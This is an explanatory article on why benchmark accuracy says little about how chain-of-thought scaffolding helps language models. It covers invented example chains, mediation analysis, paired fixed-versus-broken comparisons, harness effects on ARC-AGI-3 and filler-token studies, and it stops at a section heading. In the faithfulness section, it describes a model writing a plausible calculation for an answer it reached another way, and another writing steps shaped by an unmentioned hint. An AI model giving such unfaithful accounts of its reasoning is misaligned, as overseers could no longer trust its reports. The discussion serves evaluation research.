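# What benchmark accuracy leaves out about chain-of-thought scaffolding in language models

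## What is chain-of-thought scaffolding, and what does benchmark accuracy measure?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer a question immediately, or it can first write intermediate steps, such as a subtotal, a restated condition or a list of cases. The text between the question and the final answer is the model's chain of thought. A scaffold is any prompt, template, procedure or training that makes a model write such steps before answering. Scaffolding is compared with direct answering, in which the model answers immediately. On many tasks, especially in arithmetic and symbolic logic, models score far higher with a scaffold than without one. The score counts right answers, but a model can reach a right answer in more than one way.

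### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time; sampling draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, write the probability of the k-th token as

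$$P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, \text{question}, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

where everything to the right of the bar is text that the model already has in front of it. By the time the model reaches its answer, that text includes every step it has written.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input text to the probabilities for the next token. The input goes through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers at every token position, the model's internal activations, into a new list. The number of layers is the same for a trivial sum as for a hard proof. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass can carry out a fixed sequence of operations but cannot keep going for as many steps as a problem turns out to need, because it has no mechanism for deciding when to stop.

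Writing steps down gets around the limit. Once a model has written "96 cookies", the 96 is in its input on the next pass, and the model can start from there. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through a written token. Nwadike and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that, under idealised assumptions, a transformer that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The theorem establishes what written steps make possible. It takes experiments to find out whether a particular model uses its steps this way on a particular question, because the model may make little use of them even though they are always in its input.

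### From worked examples to reasoning models

Researchers saw the benefit of written steps in training before they saw it in prompting. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, usually used to measure its size) on school maths. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a full solution first, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give just the answer.

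Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without training. An ordinary "few-shot" prompt puts a few example questions and their answers before the new question. Wei and colleagues added the working to each example, making it what *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) writes as a triple of input, chain of thought and output. With eight handwritten examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, the set of maths problems that Cobbe and colleagues had built. The effect depended on the size of the model and the difficulty of the problems. A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters dropped from 4.0% to 2.4%, and Wei and colleagues observed that small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps. On the easiest one-step problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without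 the working.

A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step" after the question. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

Their method was also an early fixed template. It calls the model twice, which makes it unusually easy to see how the steps go back into the model as input. The first prompt contains the question and the trigger sentence, and the model writes its steps. The software then pastes the question, the trigger and the model's steps into a second prompt, which ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Between the two calls, the chain of thought is ordinary text that anyone could edit. Other templates prescribe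 the form of the steps. For a robot-planning task, Wei and colleagues wrote examples that first explain what the user wants and then list numbered actions. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats plans and program-like decompositions as ways to constrain which step may follow which.

Wang and colleagues, whose formula appears above, changed the number of chains. They sampled 40 per question and kept the most common final answer, a method they call self-consistency. In the textbook account that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives, the rule is a simple count. For each possible answer a, let n(a) be the number of chains that end in it:

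$$n(a) = \sum_{k} \mathbb{1}(\hat{a}_k = a)$$

The final answer is the one with the largest count. Here â_k is the answer at the end of the k-th chain, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The idea is that sound chains of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with a single greedy chain to 74.4% with the vote. The vote counts only the answers, so a chain that reaches the right answer through bad working counts as much as a good one.

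OpenAI then built the scaffold into a model through training. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it responds. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described such models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick.

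The Chinese company DeepSeek published more of its training method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek rewarded its experimental model R1-Zero only for reaching a correct final result, which software checked by matching the answer or running the code, and for responding in the required format. The training used no human-written reasoning, and the reward did not grade the reasoning steps. The resulting chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek addressed these problems by training first on thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning that also favoured a consistent language.

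Models with this kind of training are called reasoning models. OpenAI has deprecated o1, but frontier models now write a long chain of thought by default, so a researcher who wants direct answers for comparison has to suppress the chain.

### How a benchmark marks an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and have a numerical answer. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the field get 65% of them right, and skilled outsiders with unrestricted web access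 get 34%.

To mark a response, software extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the reference. A match earns one point and anything else earns zero. Accuracy is the average over all N questions, and the accuracy gain is the accuracy with the scaffold minus the accuracy with direct answering on the same questions:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat{a}_i = a_i), \qquad \text{gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{scaffold}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{direct}}$$

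The gain for PaLM with worked examples on GSM8K is 56.9 − 17.9 = 39.0 percentage points. This is a net figure, because a scaffold can also turn some right answers into wrong ones.

These formulas don't include the written steps, so accuracy is an outcome-level measure, one based only on final answers. A process-level measure assesses the written steps, their effect on the answer, or the computation inside the model. Nwadike and colleagues are among those who want evaluators to report process-level measures too.

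Extracting the answer is simpler when the model chooses from fixed options than when it writes free text. For direct answering on MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues end the prompt with "Answer:" and take whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability, so the model always returns a valid option. With free text, Kojima and colleagues keep the first number they find, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375.

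Their results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, depended heavily on the phrase that asked for the answer. When the phrase was specific to the answer format, direct answering scored 12.7% and step-by-step prompting 54.8%, a gain of 42 points. With the plain phrase "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, a loss of two points. Random guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the 12.7% score probably means that many responses contained no yes or no for the software to find, and that most of the apparent gain came from fixing this. Kojima and colleagues list commonsense questions among the tasks where their prompt did not help.

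### Three chains with the same mark

Even if the extraction works perfectly, the mark leaves out a good deal, as a sample problem from GSM8K illustrates. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The reference answer is 6. The three chains below are invented, and each earns the point.

The sound chain is "Four batches of 2 dozen make 8 dozen. 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. 96 / 16 = 6. The answer is 6." We assume that the model actually got each number from the step before it.

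The cancelling chain reads: "4 + 2 = 6 dozen. 6 × 12 = 72 cookies. 72 / 12 = 6. The answer is 6." It adds where it should multiply, then divides by the 12 cookies in a dozen instead of the 16 people. The total and the divisor are both too small, and the two errors cancel. We again assume that the model got its answer from these steps.

The guessing chain matches the sound chain word for word, but here the model already favoured 6 before it wrote the first word, perhaps because its training data included a near-copy of the problem. It then wrote a calculation that leads to 6, and it would have answered 6 whatever the calculation had come to.

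Lucky chains do occur in practice. Wei and colleagues give an example from Google's LaMDA, which had to work out how many of 36 penguins were still sunbathing after a third went swimming and another third went into a cave. The model calculated that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then answered 12 without subtracting either group from 36. The answer was correct because the number still sunbathing also happened to be 12.

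Nwadike and colleagues call a chain valid when each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. The cancelling chain is not valid. A reader can check validity from the text alone, without access to the model. The sound chain and the guessing chain have the same text, so they are equally valid.

Causal dependence is how much the answer changes when the written steps are changed. To test it, an experimenter edits a step and lets the model continue. If the experimenter changes 96 to 112 in the sound chain, the model should divide by 16 and answer 7. If the experimenter changes 72 to 84 in the cancelling chain, the model should divide by 12 and again answer 7. In the guessing chain, the model still answers 6 after the same edit. Cai and colleagues warn about this sort of case, in which a chain of thought is fluent and consistent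 but causally disconnected from the answer.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to establish because it depends on whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer, which nobody can tell from the text alone. The cancelling chain is faithful because it shows the model adding 4 and 2, which the model did. The guessing chain is unfaithful because it presents a division as the source of a number that came from somewhere else. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a chain suggests how a model *might* have arrived at its answer, but that fully explaining the underlying computation remained an open question.

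Faithfulness is distinct from causal dependence, though Nwadike and colleagues come close to equating the two. They define a faithful chain as one that reflects the information the model relied on, and then propose editing the steps as a simple test for it. The test is informative, but a chain can have either property without the other. If the guessing model had written, "I think I have seen this one and the answer is 6; the arithmetic agrees," editing the arithmetic would still leave the answer at 6. The answer would not depend on the calculation, yet the text would accurately report where the answer came from.

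Suppose the prompt mentions that Beth's teacher expects the answer 6. The model writes the cancelling chain, dividing by 12 because that gives 6, and takes its answer from the last line. Changing 72 to 84 in the chain would change the answer to 7, so the answer does depend on the steps. But the steps never mention the teacher's expectation, which is the reason the model wrote them that way.

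## Why can the same accuracy gain come from different processes?

Each of the three cookie chains scores a point by a different process. An accuracy gain adds up many such points, so it also leaves the process behind them uncertain. Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when rival theories fit the evidence equally well. Nwadike and colleagues borrow the term to call answer accuracy an underdetermined proxy for reasoning.

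They distinguish three ways a model can get a question right. It can memorise the answer. One MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and nobody could derive "appeal to ignorance" from the question alone. A model can also answer by association, which they call comprehension. One question in CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, has Sammy wanting to go where the people are, and the link between "people" and the option "populated areas" is enough to answer it. Or a model can search through intermediate steps until it finds a connection, which they call reasoning.

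The question alone doesn't show whether a model worked out its answer or produced it from habit. A model that has seen three problems like those in GSM8K may have to work out the fourth, they argue, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next from habit.

### Two paths from the question to the answer

When a model answers directly, the only causal path runs from the question to the answer. A scaffold adds a second path, in which the question affects the written steps and the steps affect the answer. The direct path remains because the question is still in the model's input when it writes its answer. The model can therefore reach the answer through the steps, as in the sound chain, or directly from the question, as in the guessing chain, where the steps have no effect on the answer.

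Statisticians call a variable in the middle of a causal path a mediator. The indirect effect of a cause runs through the mediator, the direct effect bypasses it, and the total effect combines the two. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for researchers in physics education, works through a simple linear case. The direct effect is 0.35. The two links of the indirect path have strengths 0.2 and 0.65, so the indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 and the total is 0.48. A researcher who compares only the cause and the outcome gets 0.48, and would get the same number if the direct effect were zero and the indirect effect were 0.48.

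*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this scheme to language models, with the chain of thought as the mediator between question and answer. To study a scaffold, we can take the scaffold itself as the cause. Let Y(s, r) be the accuracy when the prompt is s and the text before the answer is r. Here s = 1 stands for the scaffold's prompt and s = 0 for the direct prompt; R₁ is the chain that the model writes with the scaffold, and R₀ is the empty text that comes before a direct answer. Then

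$$\text{gain} = Y(1,R_1) - Y(0,R_0) = \underbrace{[Y(1,R_1) - Y(1,R_0)]}_{\text{through the text}} + \underbrace{[Y(1,R_0) - Y(0,R_0)]}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

The accuracy gain is the total effect. Splitting it requires Y(1, R₀), the accuracy when the prompt asks for steps but the model has to answer without writing any. Ordinary benchmark comparisons don't measure this. Suppose direct answering scores 60 and the scaffold scores 80. If Y(1, R₀) were 62, 18 of the 20 points would come through the written steps. If it were 75, only 5 would, and the other 15 would come from something like a clearer instruction about the answer format.

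*BayesGmed* (2022), which describes a software package for this kind of analysis, calls the two parts the natural indirect and natural direct effects. It also warns that the split is less simple when the direct effect changes with the mediator. For example, a format instruction might have little effect when the text is empty but a large effect when the text is a long chain full of numbers. The size of the "other routes" would then depend on which text the experimenter holds fixed.

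Even the part of the gain that comes through the chain's text combines the effects of its content and of the extra computation it gives the model, and separating these effects takes further controls. If the comparison is fair and the sample is large enough, the gain shows that the scaffold improved some answers.

### Fixed and broken answers

A researcher can learn more from the same data by comparing the model's answers to each question with and without the scaffold. For example, two hypothetical scaffolds, A and B, could each raise accuracy on 100 questions from 60% to 80%.

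| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the scaffold | 60 | 45 |
| Fixed (wrong without, right with) | 20 | 35 |
| Broken (right without, wrong with) | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong with and without the scaffold | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy without → with | 60 → 80 | 60 → 80 |

Scaffolds A and B both raise accuracy by 20 points. A only corrects wrong answers, while B changes the outcome on half of the questions and makes the model miss a quarter of the questions it previously got right. Anyone choosing between them for medical or legal work would want to know about this difference.

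*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) sets out McNemar's test for this comparison. The test uses only the questions that the scaffold fixed or broke. If the scaffold made no difference, each of these would be as likely to be fixed as broken. Under that assumption, the test computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. This probability is about two in a million for A (20 fixed, 0 broken) and about seven in a thousand for B (35 fixed, 15 broken). Both gains would count as statistically significant at the usual threshold of one in twenty.

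The paired table doesn't show which process produced the answers. Scaffold A's 20 fixed answers could come from sound reasoning chains, from chains whose errors cancel out, or from the extra computation alone. On the 60 questions the model got right with and without the scaffold, the steps may have done nothing, or the model may have calculated answers it would otherwise have recalled. Some answers may also have changed by chance. If the model is right half of the time on 40 of the questions, whatever the prompt, a scaffold with no effect will appear to fix about ten and break about ten.

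Some published comparisons look more like A. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares models with and without extended thinking on 1,037 practice questions for the American law school admission test. With thinking on, GPT-5 gained 38 questions and lost 3, while Claude Opus 4 gained 33 and lost 7. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models judged other responses. They got 16.58% of the reasoning items right only with thinking and 1.72% only without it.

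Reading a model's reasoning steps can show that it stated the right fact but gave an answer that contradicted it. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) includes a question about which drug treats acute gout. The model correctly chose colchicine when it answered directly. With step-by-step prompting, it wrote that colchicine works for acute flares and that allopurinol is for chronic gout, then raised concerns about side effects and chose allopurinol.

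### How much of the difference is noise?

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same setup. Using one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, they ran each of ten strategies 30 times on each of six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. On a scale from 0 to 1, direct answering averaged 0.13, a single chain of thought 0.28, and the best strategy, which coordinates a group of model agents, 0.45. More scaffolding didn't reliably raise the score. Self-consistency, the voting method that had helped PaLM so much, averaged 0.23, below a single chain, and one form of tree search averaged 0.09, below direct answering.

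The strategies' scores overlapped a good deal across runs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the top strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a researcher who ran each strategy once would have missed its lead almost a quarter of the time. Greedy decoding didn't shrink the spread between runs, so random sampling of tokens can't be the whole explanation. Potamitis and colleagues suspect the providers' servers, among other things. Better prompts and answer extraction raised the average scores but didn't change the spread.

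They also split up the variance in scores on individual questions. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for 1.2% of it, but 24.8% remained unexplained after they had allowed for the task, question, strategy and number of tokens. Questions that a model gets right in one run and wrong in another would fall into that remainder. Average accuracy can therefore look fairly steady while the set of questions answered correctly keeps changing.

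Models with similar average accuracy can also differ in which answers they give. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, any two gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. On GPQA, the range was 17% to 32%. These figures include questions that both models got wrong with different answers, so they can overstate how often only one model was right. They also compare models, whereas this section is about scaffolds.

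Yang and Wang rule out random noise as the cause of disagreement on a third of the questions because the models used deterministic decoding. The ReasonBENCH results weaken that argument, though rerun noise would have to be very large to explain that much disagreement. Yang and Wang's simulation shows how treating equally accurate systems as interchangeable can distort results. Two simulated annotators, 93.6% and 93.8% accurate, labelled patient records for a drug trial in which the true effect was 1.0. The one that mostly missed adverse reactions in treated patients produced an estimate of 0.37, while the one that mostly missed them in untreated patients produced 1.43. An annotator that was only 85% accurate but made random errors came closer than either, at 0.62.

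### Where the gains are

By 2024 researchers were using step-by-step prompts for almost every kind of task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step prompting and direct answering from 110 papers. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, accuracy was 56.1% with direct answering and 56.8% with step-by-step prompting. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern.

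On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The equals sign is a crude marker of maths, and a slightly circular one, since a question can count as maths because the scaffold led the model to write an equation. But the pattern is strong enough that an average gain on MMLU shouldn't be read as a gain in law or history.

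Sprague and colleagues then added conditions to separate planning from execution, which accuracy alone can't do. For the maths problems, the model first turned the question into a short Python program. It then stated the answer at once in one condition and worked through the program step by step in another. In a third, a Python interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, writing the program and then answering at once produced only a small part of the gain. Working through the steps did better, and the interpreter usually did best. The researchers conclude that on symbolic problems a chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out calculations and keep track of the results.

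Those were prompted models, most of them without training to write long chains. Recent results still show an uneven pattern:

- For Claude Opus 4, the whole benefit of thinking in the law school test came from logical reasoning (3.9 points). Reading comprehension moved by 0.2.
- *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) scores knowledge and reasoning separately, and finds that chain-of-thought prompting systematically raises reasoning scores but not knowledge scores.
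- In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a dataset of fine-grained emotions. On simpler sentiment tasks it lowered the score in 36% to 57% of comparisons.

Some of the losses come from questions where the model's first idea was right. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is wrong, but hurt on some trick questions about physics and wording. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes when thinking was on. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer deliberation to failure on questions about what other people believe. That link alone is weak evidence that longer deliberation causes the failures, because a confusing question may cause both the long chain and the wrong answer.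 However, limiting thinking tokens also helped.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tested whether thinking lowers accuracy in Qwen3 models that can switch it on and off, and found limited evidence that it does for most types of answer. Whether a scaffold lowers accuracy seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

A scaffold can also change a model's predictions when the accuracy gain is about zero. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), language models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking moved accuracy by no more than two points, but for one model, Gemma 4, it raised the variance of the predictions from 0.83 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is parity.

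### Fewer mistakes or better recovery

A gain can have different sources even when the models and the type of training stay the same. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained models, mostly from the same families, on six benchmarks. The researchers had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses for failures such as invalid inferences, skipped steps and reasoning worked backwards from the answer. They then calculated a recovery rate, which is how often responses with at least one failure still ended in the right answer.

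On MathVista and MMMU, two benchmarks with images, the reasoning models had fewer logical failures than the ordinary models (32% to 45%, against 53% to 55%) and recovered from them at about the same rate. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning models had more logical failures (51.1% against 41.4%) but recovered from them more often (16.8% against 6.3%). On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, the ordinary models scored higher (58.4% against 54.1%). They took more shortcuts, which worked on those questions.

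The final scores would not have shown these differences in process, but the evidence for them is limited. GPT-4o saw the correct answer along with each response, which may have made it more likely to find fault with chains that reached a wrong answer. The ordinary models were also often prompted to work step by step, so the comparison is mainly between two ways of writing steps and is weaker evidence about the difference between writing steps and not writing them. The labels also do not establish that the answers came from the steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by editing the steps, and finds that how much the answers depend on them varies with the difficulty of the task.

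### When the score has nowhere to go

A model that scores 95% without a scaffold can gain at most five points from one. On a letter-counting task in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), the combined accuracy of six models rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. Two Claude models scored 100% both ways, so the researchers had no accuracy gain to test. The scores don't show whether, or how much, reasoning changed how those two models counted.

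When accuracy is close to 100%, a scaffold's effect is also biased towards small losses. If a model answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly, a scaffold can fix at most two answers but can break up to 98. This problem already arises with frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems.

### One model, two harnesses

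A harness is the software that runs a model through a task. It passes in each observation, controls how much of the history the model can see, and carries out the model's actions. It covers more than a chain of thought because it can also include memory, summaries and tools.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so it isn't simply a share of right answers. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lower score comes from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction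 to condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures also come from different effort settings, maximum and high. At high effort in both harnesses, the scores are 54.8% and 99.9%. In the right-hand column, more effort seems to make almost no difference with the adapter, but the scores are again close to the ceiling. At 96.7%, only 3.3 points were left to gain, so we can't tell whether reasoning had become less important to how the model plays. Comparing scores across the columns is more misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the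 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the Standard harness.

OpenAI had an explanation for the effect of the harness before Astra came out. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained its reasoning and used compaction. The official harness had discarded the private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. This explanation is plausible, and the model also needed only about a sixth of the output tokens with the new settings. But OpenAI turned on both settings together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the 25-point gain.

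At an effort of "none", Astra scores 61.5 points higher with the adapter than with the Standard harness, which makes the gain harder to explain. If that setting means the model writes no private reasoning, the adapter has none to preserve. Compaction might account for the difference, or the model might be reasoning in the visible text of the conversation.

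## Is it what the steps say, or only the extra computation?

In the cookie problem, the sound chain begins "Four batches of 2 dozen make 8 dozen. 8 × 12 = 96 cookies." Suppose a model answers 6 after writing this but gets the problem wrong when it answers directly. The text could have helped in several ways.

It may have stored an intermediate result. Once the 96 is on the page, the model only has to divide it by 16.

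The text may also have helped by adding computation, since every extra token gives the model another position at which to process the question, whatever the token is. If that is the whole explanation, a row of dots of the same length should work just as well.

The steps may help because they bring a relevant fact into the context. A model that writes "a dozen is 12" can then use that fact when it answers. If so, the order of the steps would matter less than what they mention.

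Finally, any worked examples in the prompt may have shown a model that could already solve such problems how to lay out its work and where to put the answer. This can't explain every gain, because Kojima and colleagues got large gains from a single sentence with no examples.

More than one explanation can hold at once, and the mix probably varies from task to task. Theory narrows the options a little.

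### What a fixed number of layers can't do

A ball starts under the first of five cups. Someone swaps pairs of cups 200 times, and the model has to output the ball's final position. Each swap's effect on the ball depends on where the previous swaps left it.

In a single forward pass, each layer can use results from earlier layers but not from later ones. If a model handles one swap per layer, a 40-layer model can track at most 40 swaps. It could track more by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining those results in pairs, and so on, which would take eight rounds for 200 swaps. But longer games need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

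Written steps remove this limit because each token goes back in at the bottom. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible sequence of layers is

$$\text{direct answering: } L \qquad\qquad \text{with } T \text{ written tokens: } L \times (T+1)$$

If a model with 40 layers writes 50 tokens before its answer, the computation can pass through 40 × 51 = 2,040 layers in sequence instead of 40. But a token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer, so the model has to write something useful, such as "cup 4".

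Dots don't add any depth in this sense. They are the same whatever the model computes, so nothing from the top layer gets back to the bottom. They do add positions, which the model can process in parallel. That could help with a problem that splits into many independent checks, such as whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It wouldn't help a model follow the ball through a game that is too long for its layers.

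"Extra computation" can therefore mean more parallel computation, which meaningless tokens can supply, or a longer sequence of dependent operations, which needs tokens that carry results forward. A problem like the cup game requires the second kind, so the extra computation depends on what the steps say.

Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can handle any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup game at any length. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These results assume particular variants of the architecture, and the claim that a transformer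 can't do as much when it answers directly rests partly on conjectures that complexity theorists believe but haven't proved.

The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) argues that a proof about capacity doesn't establish what a trained model has learned, and that a trained model may fail at a task its architecture could perform.

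A model may also need fewer steps than a textbook solution uses. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method goes through the string one digit at a time, but a network can also count all the 1s together and check whether the total is odd. The theoretical model that Merrill and Sabharwal use for transformers allows this kind of counting. Parity is therefore a poor example of something a fixed-depth transformer can't compute, though Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) use it as one in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. Boman cites work showing that transformers can find such shortcuts for other tasks that look sequential.

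### Splitting the gain with filler

To measure how much the extra tokens contribute by themselves, a researcher can add a condition in which filler, such as a row of dots, takes the place of the steps. The accuracy gain then splits in two:

$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{(\text{accuracy}_{\text{steps}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{filler}})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(\text{accuracy}_{\text{filler}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{direct}})}_{\text{extra tokens}}$$

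Suppose a model scores 50% with direct answering, 54% after 100 dots and 80% after 100 tokens of its own reasoning. This comparison attributes 4 points of the 30-point gain to the extra tokens and 26 to the content of the reasoning. The prompt has to be the same in all three conditions so that its effect isn't counted in either part.

Most models have rarely seen a question followed by 100 dots, so the dots may distract a model as well as give it room to compute. If the extra positions added 10 points and the distraction removed 6, the score would still be 54%. The split would then attribute 4 points to the extra tokens instead of 10, and 6 too many to the content. A model that doesn't benefit from dots might also have learned to use ordinary words for extra computation. So a low filler score is weaker evidence against the extra-computation explanation than a high score is for it.

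Boman proposes comparing direct answering with answering after the model's own chain of thought, a correct chain supplied by the experimenter, a slightly corrupted chain, or irrelevant text of the same length. Boman reports no results yet, but other researchers have run parts of this comparison since 2022.

### Wrong examples and rows of dots

In their original work on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write dots instead of steps, one for each character in the equation for the problem. On GSM8K, accuracy was about the same as with direct answering. They also had models give the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, and accuracy was again about the same. The examples in that prompt still contained all the relevant facts and the same style of reasoning, so neither seemed to be enough without steps before the answer.

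Other researchers changed the reasoning in the worked examples. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Boshi Wang and colleagues gave models examples with invalid reasoning, and the models kept more than 80% to 90% of the performance they had with valid examples. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) that illogical examples helped nearly as much as logical ones on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks.

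These experiments changed the examples in the prompt, but the model still wrote its own steps for the new question. A model could read an example that adds 4 and 2 where it should multiply, learn only to work through the problem one operation at a time, and then do the new calculation correctly. Boshi Wang and colleagues did find that models given invalid examples still wrote coherent reasoning. The results are good evidence that models learn a format from the examples, but they show little about whether the model needs the numbers it writes.

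The format has to suit the problem. Pan and colleagues conclude from several such studies that the relevance and order of the examples matter more than their correctness. They also describe a 2024 study of Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, in which worked examples helped only when they closely matched the test problems. The benefit faded quickly as the problems became more complex than the examples. A model that had learned a general method from the examples should have done better on these harder problems.

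Pfau, Merrill and Bowman gave filler tokens a more favourable test in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They trained small transformers specifically to use dots, on problems that included the three-number sum described above. With the dots, the models solved problems they couldn't solve when they answered immediately, which shows that meaningless tokens can provide useful computation. Learning to use the dots was hard, however, and required specific, dense supervision. The tasks could also be split into parallel parts. Ordinary training on human text may not provide anything similar.

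In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues trained transformers on maze problems, each with a written trace of a search for the path. For some models, they paired the mazes with traces from other problems. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes better. So training on traces can raise accuracy even when the traces have nothing to do with the problem. But these were small models trained only on this task, and it's unclear how far the result applies to a language model that learned from ordinary text what "96 cookies" means.

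There is also some evidence that large general models have started to benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from about 45% to 51%, and repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Models from before 2024 had generally shown no such benefit. The gain is much smaller than the gain from real steps in maths, but we can no longer assume that extra computation alone contributes nothing in a current model.

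### Handing a model part of its own reasoning

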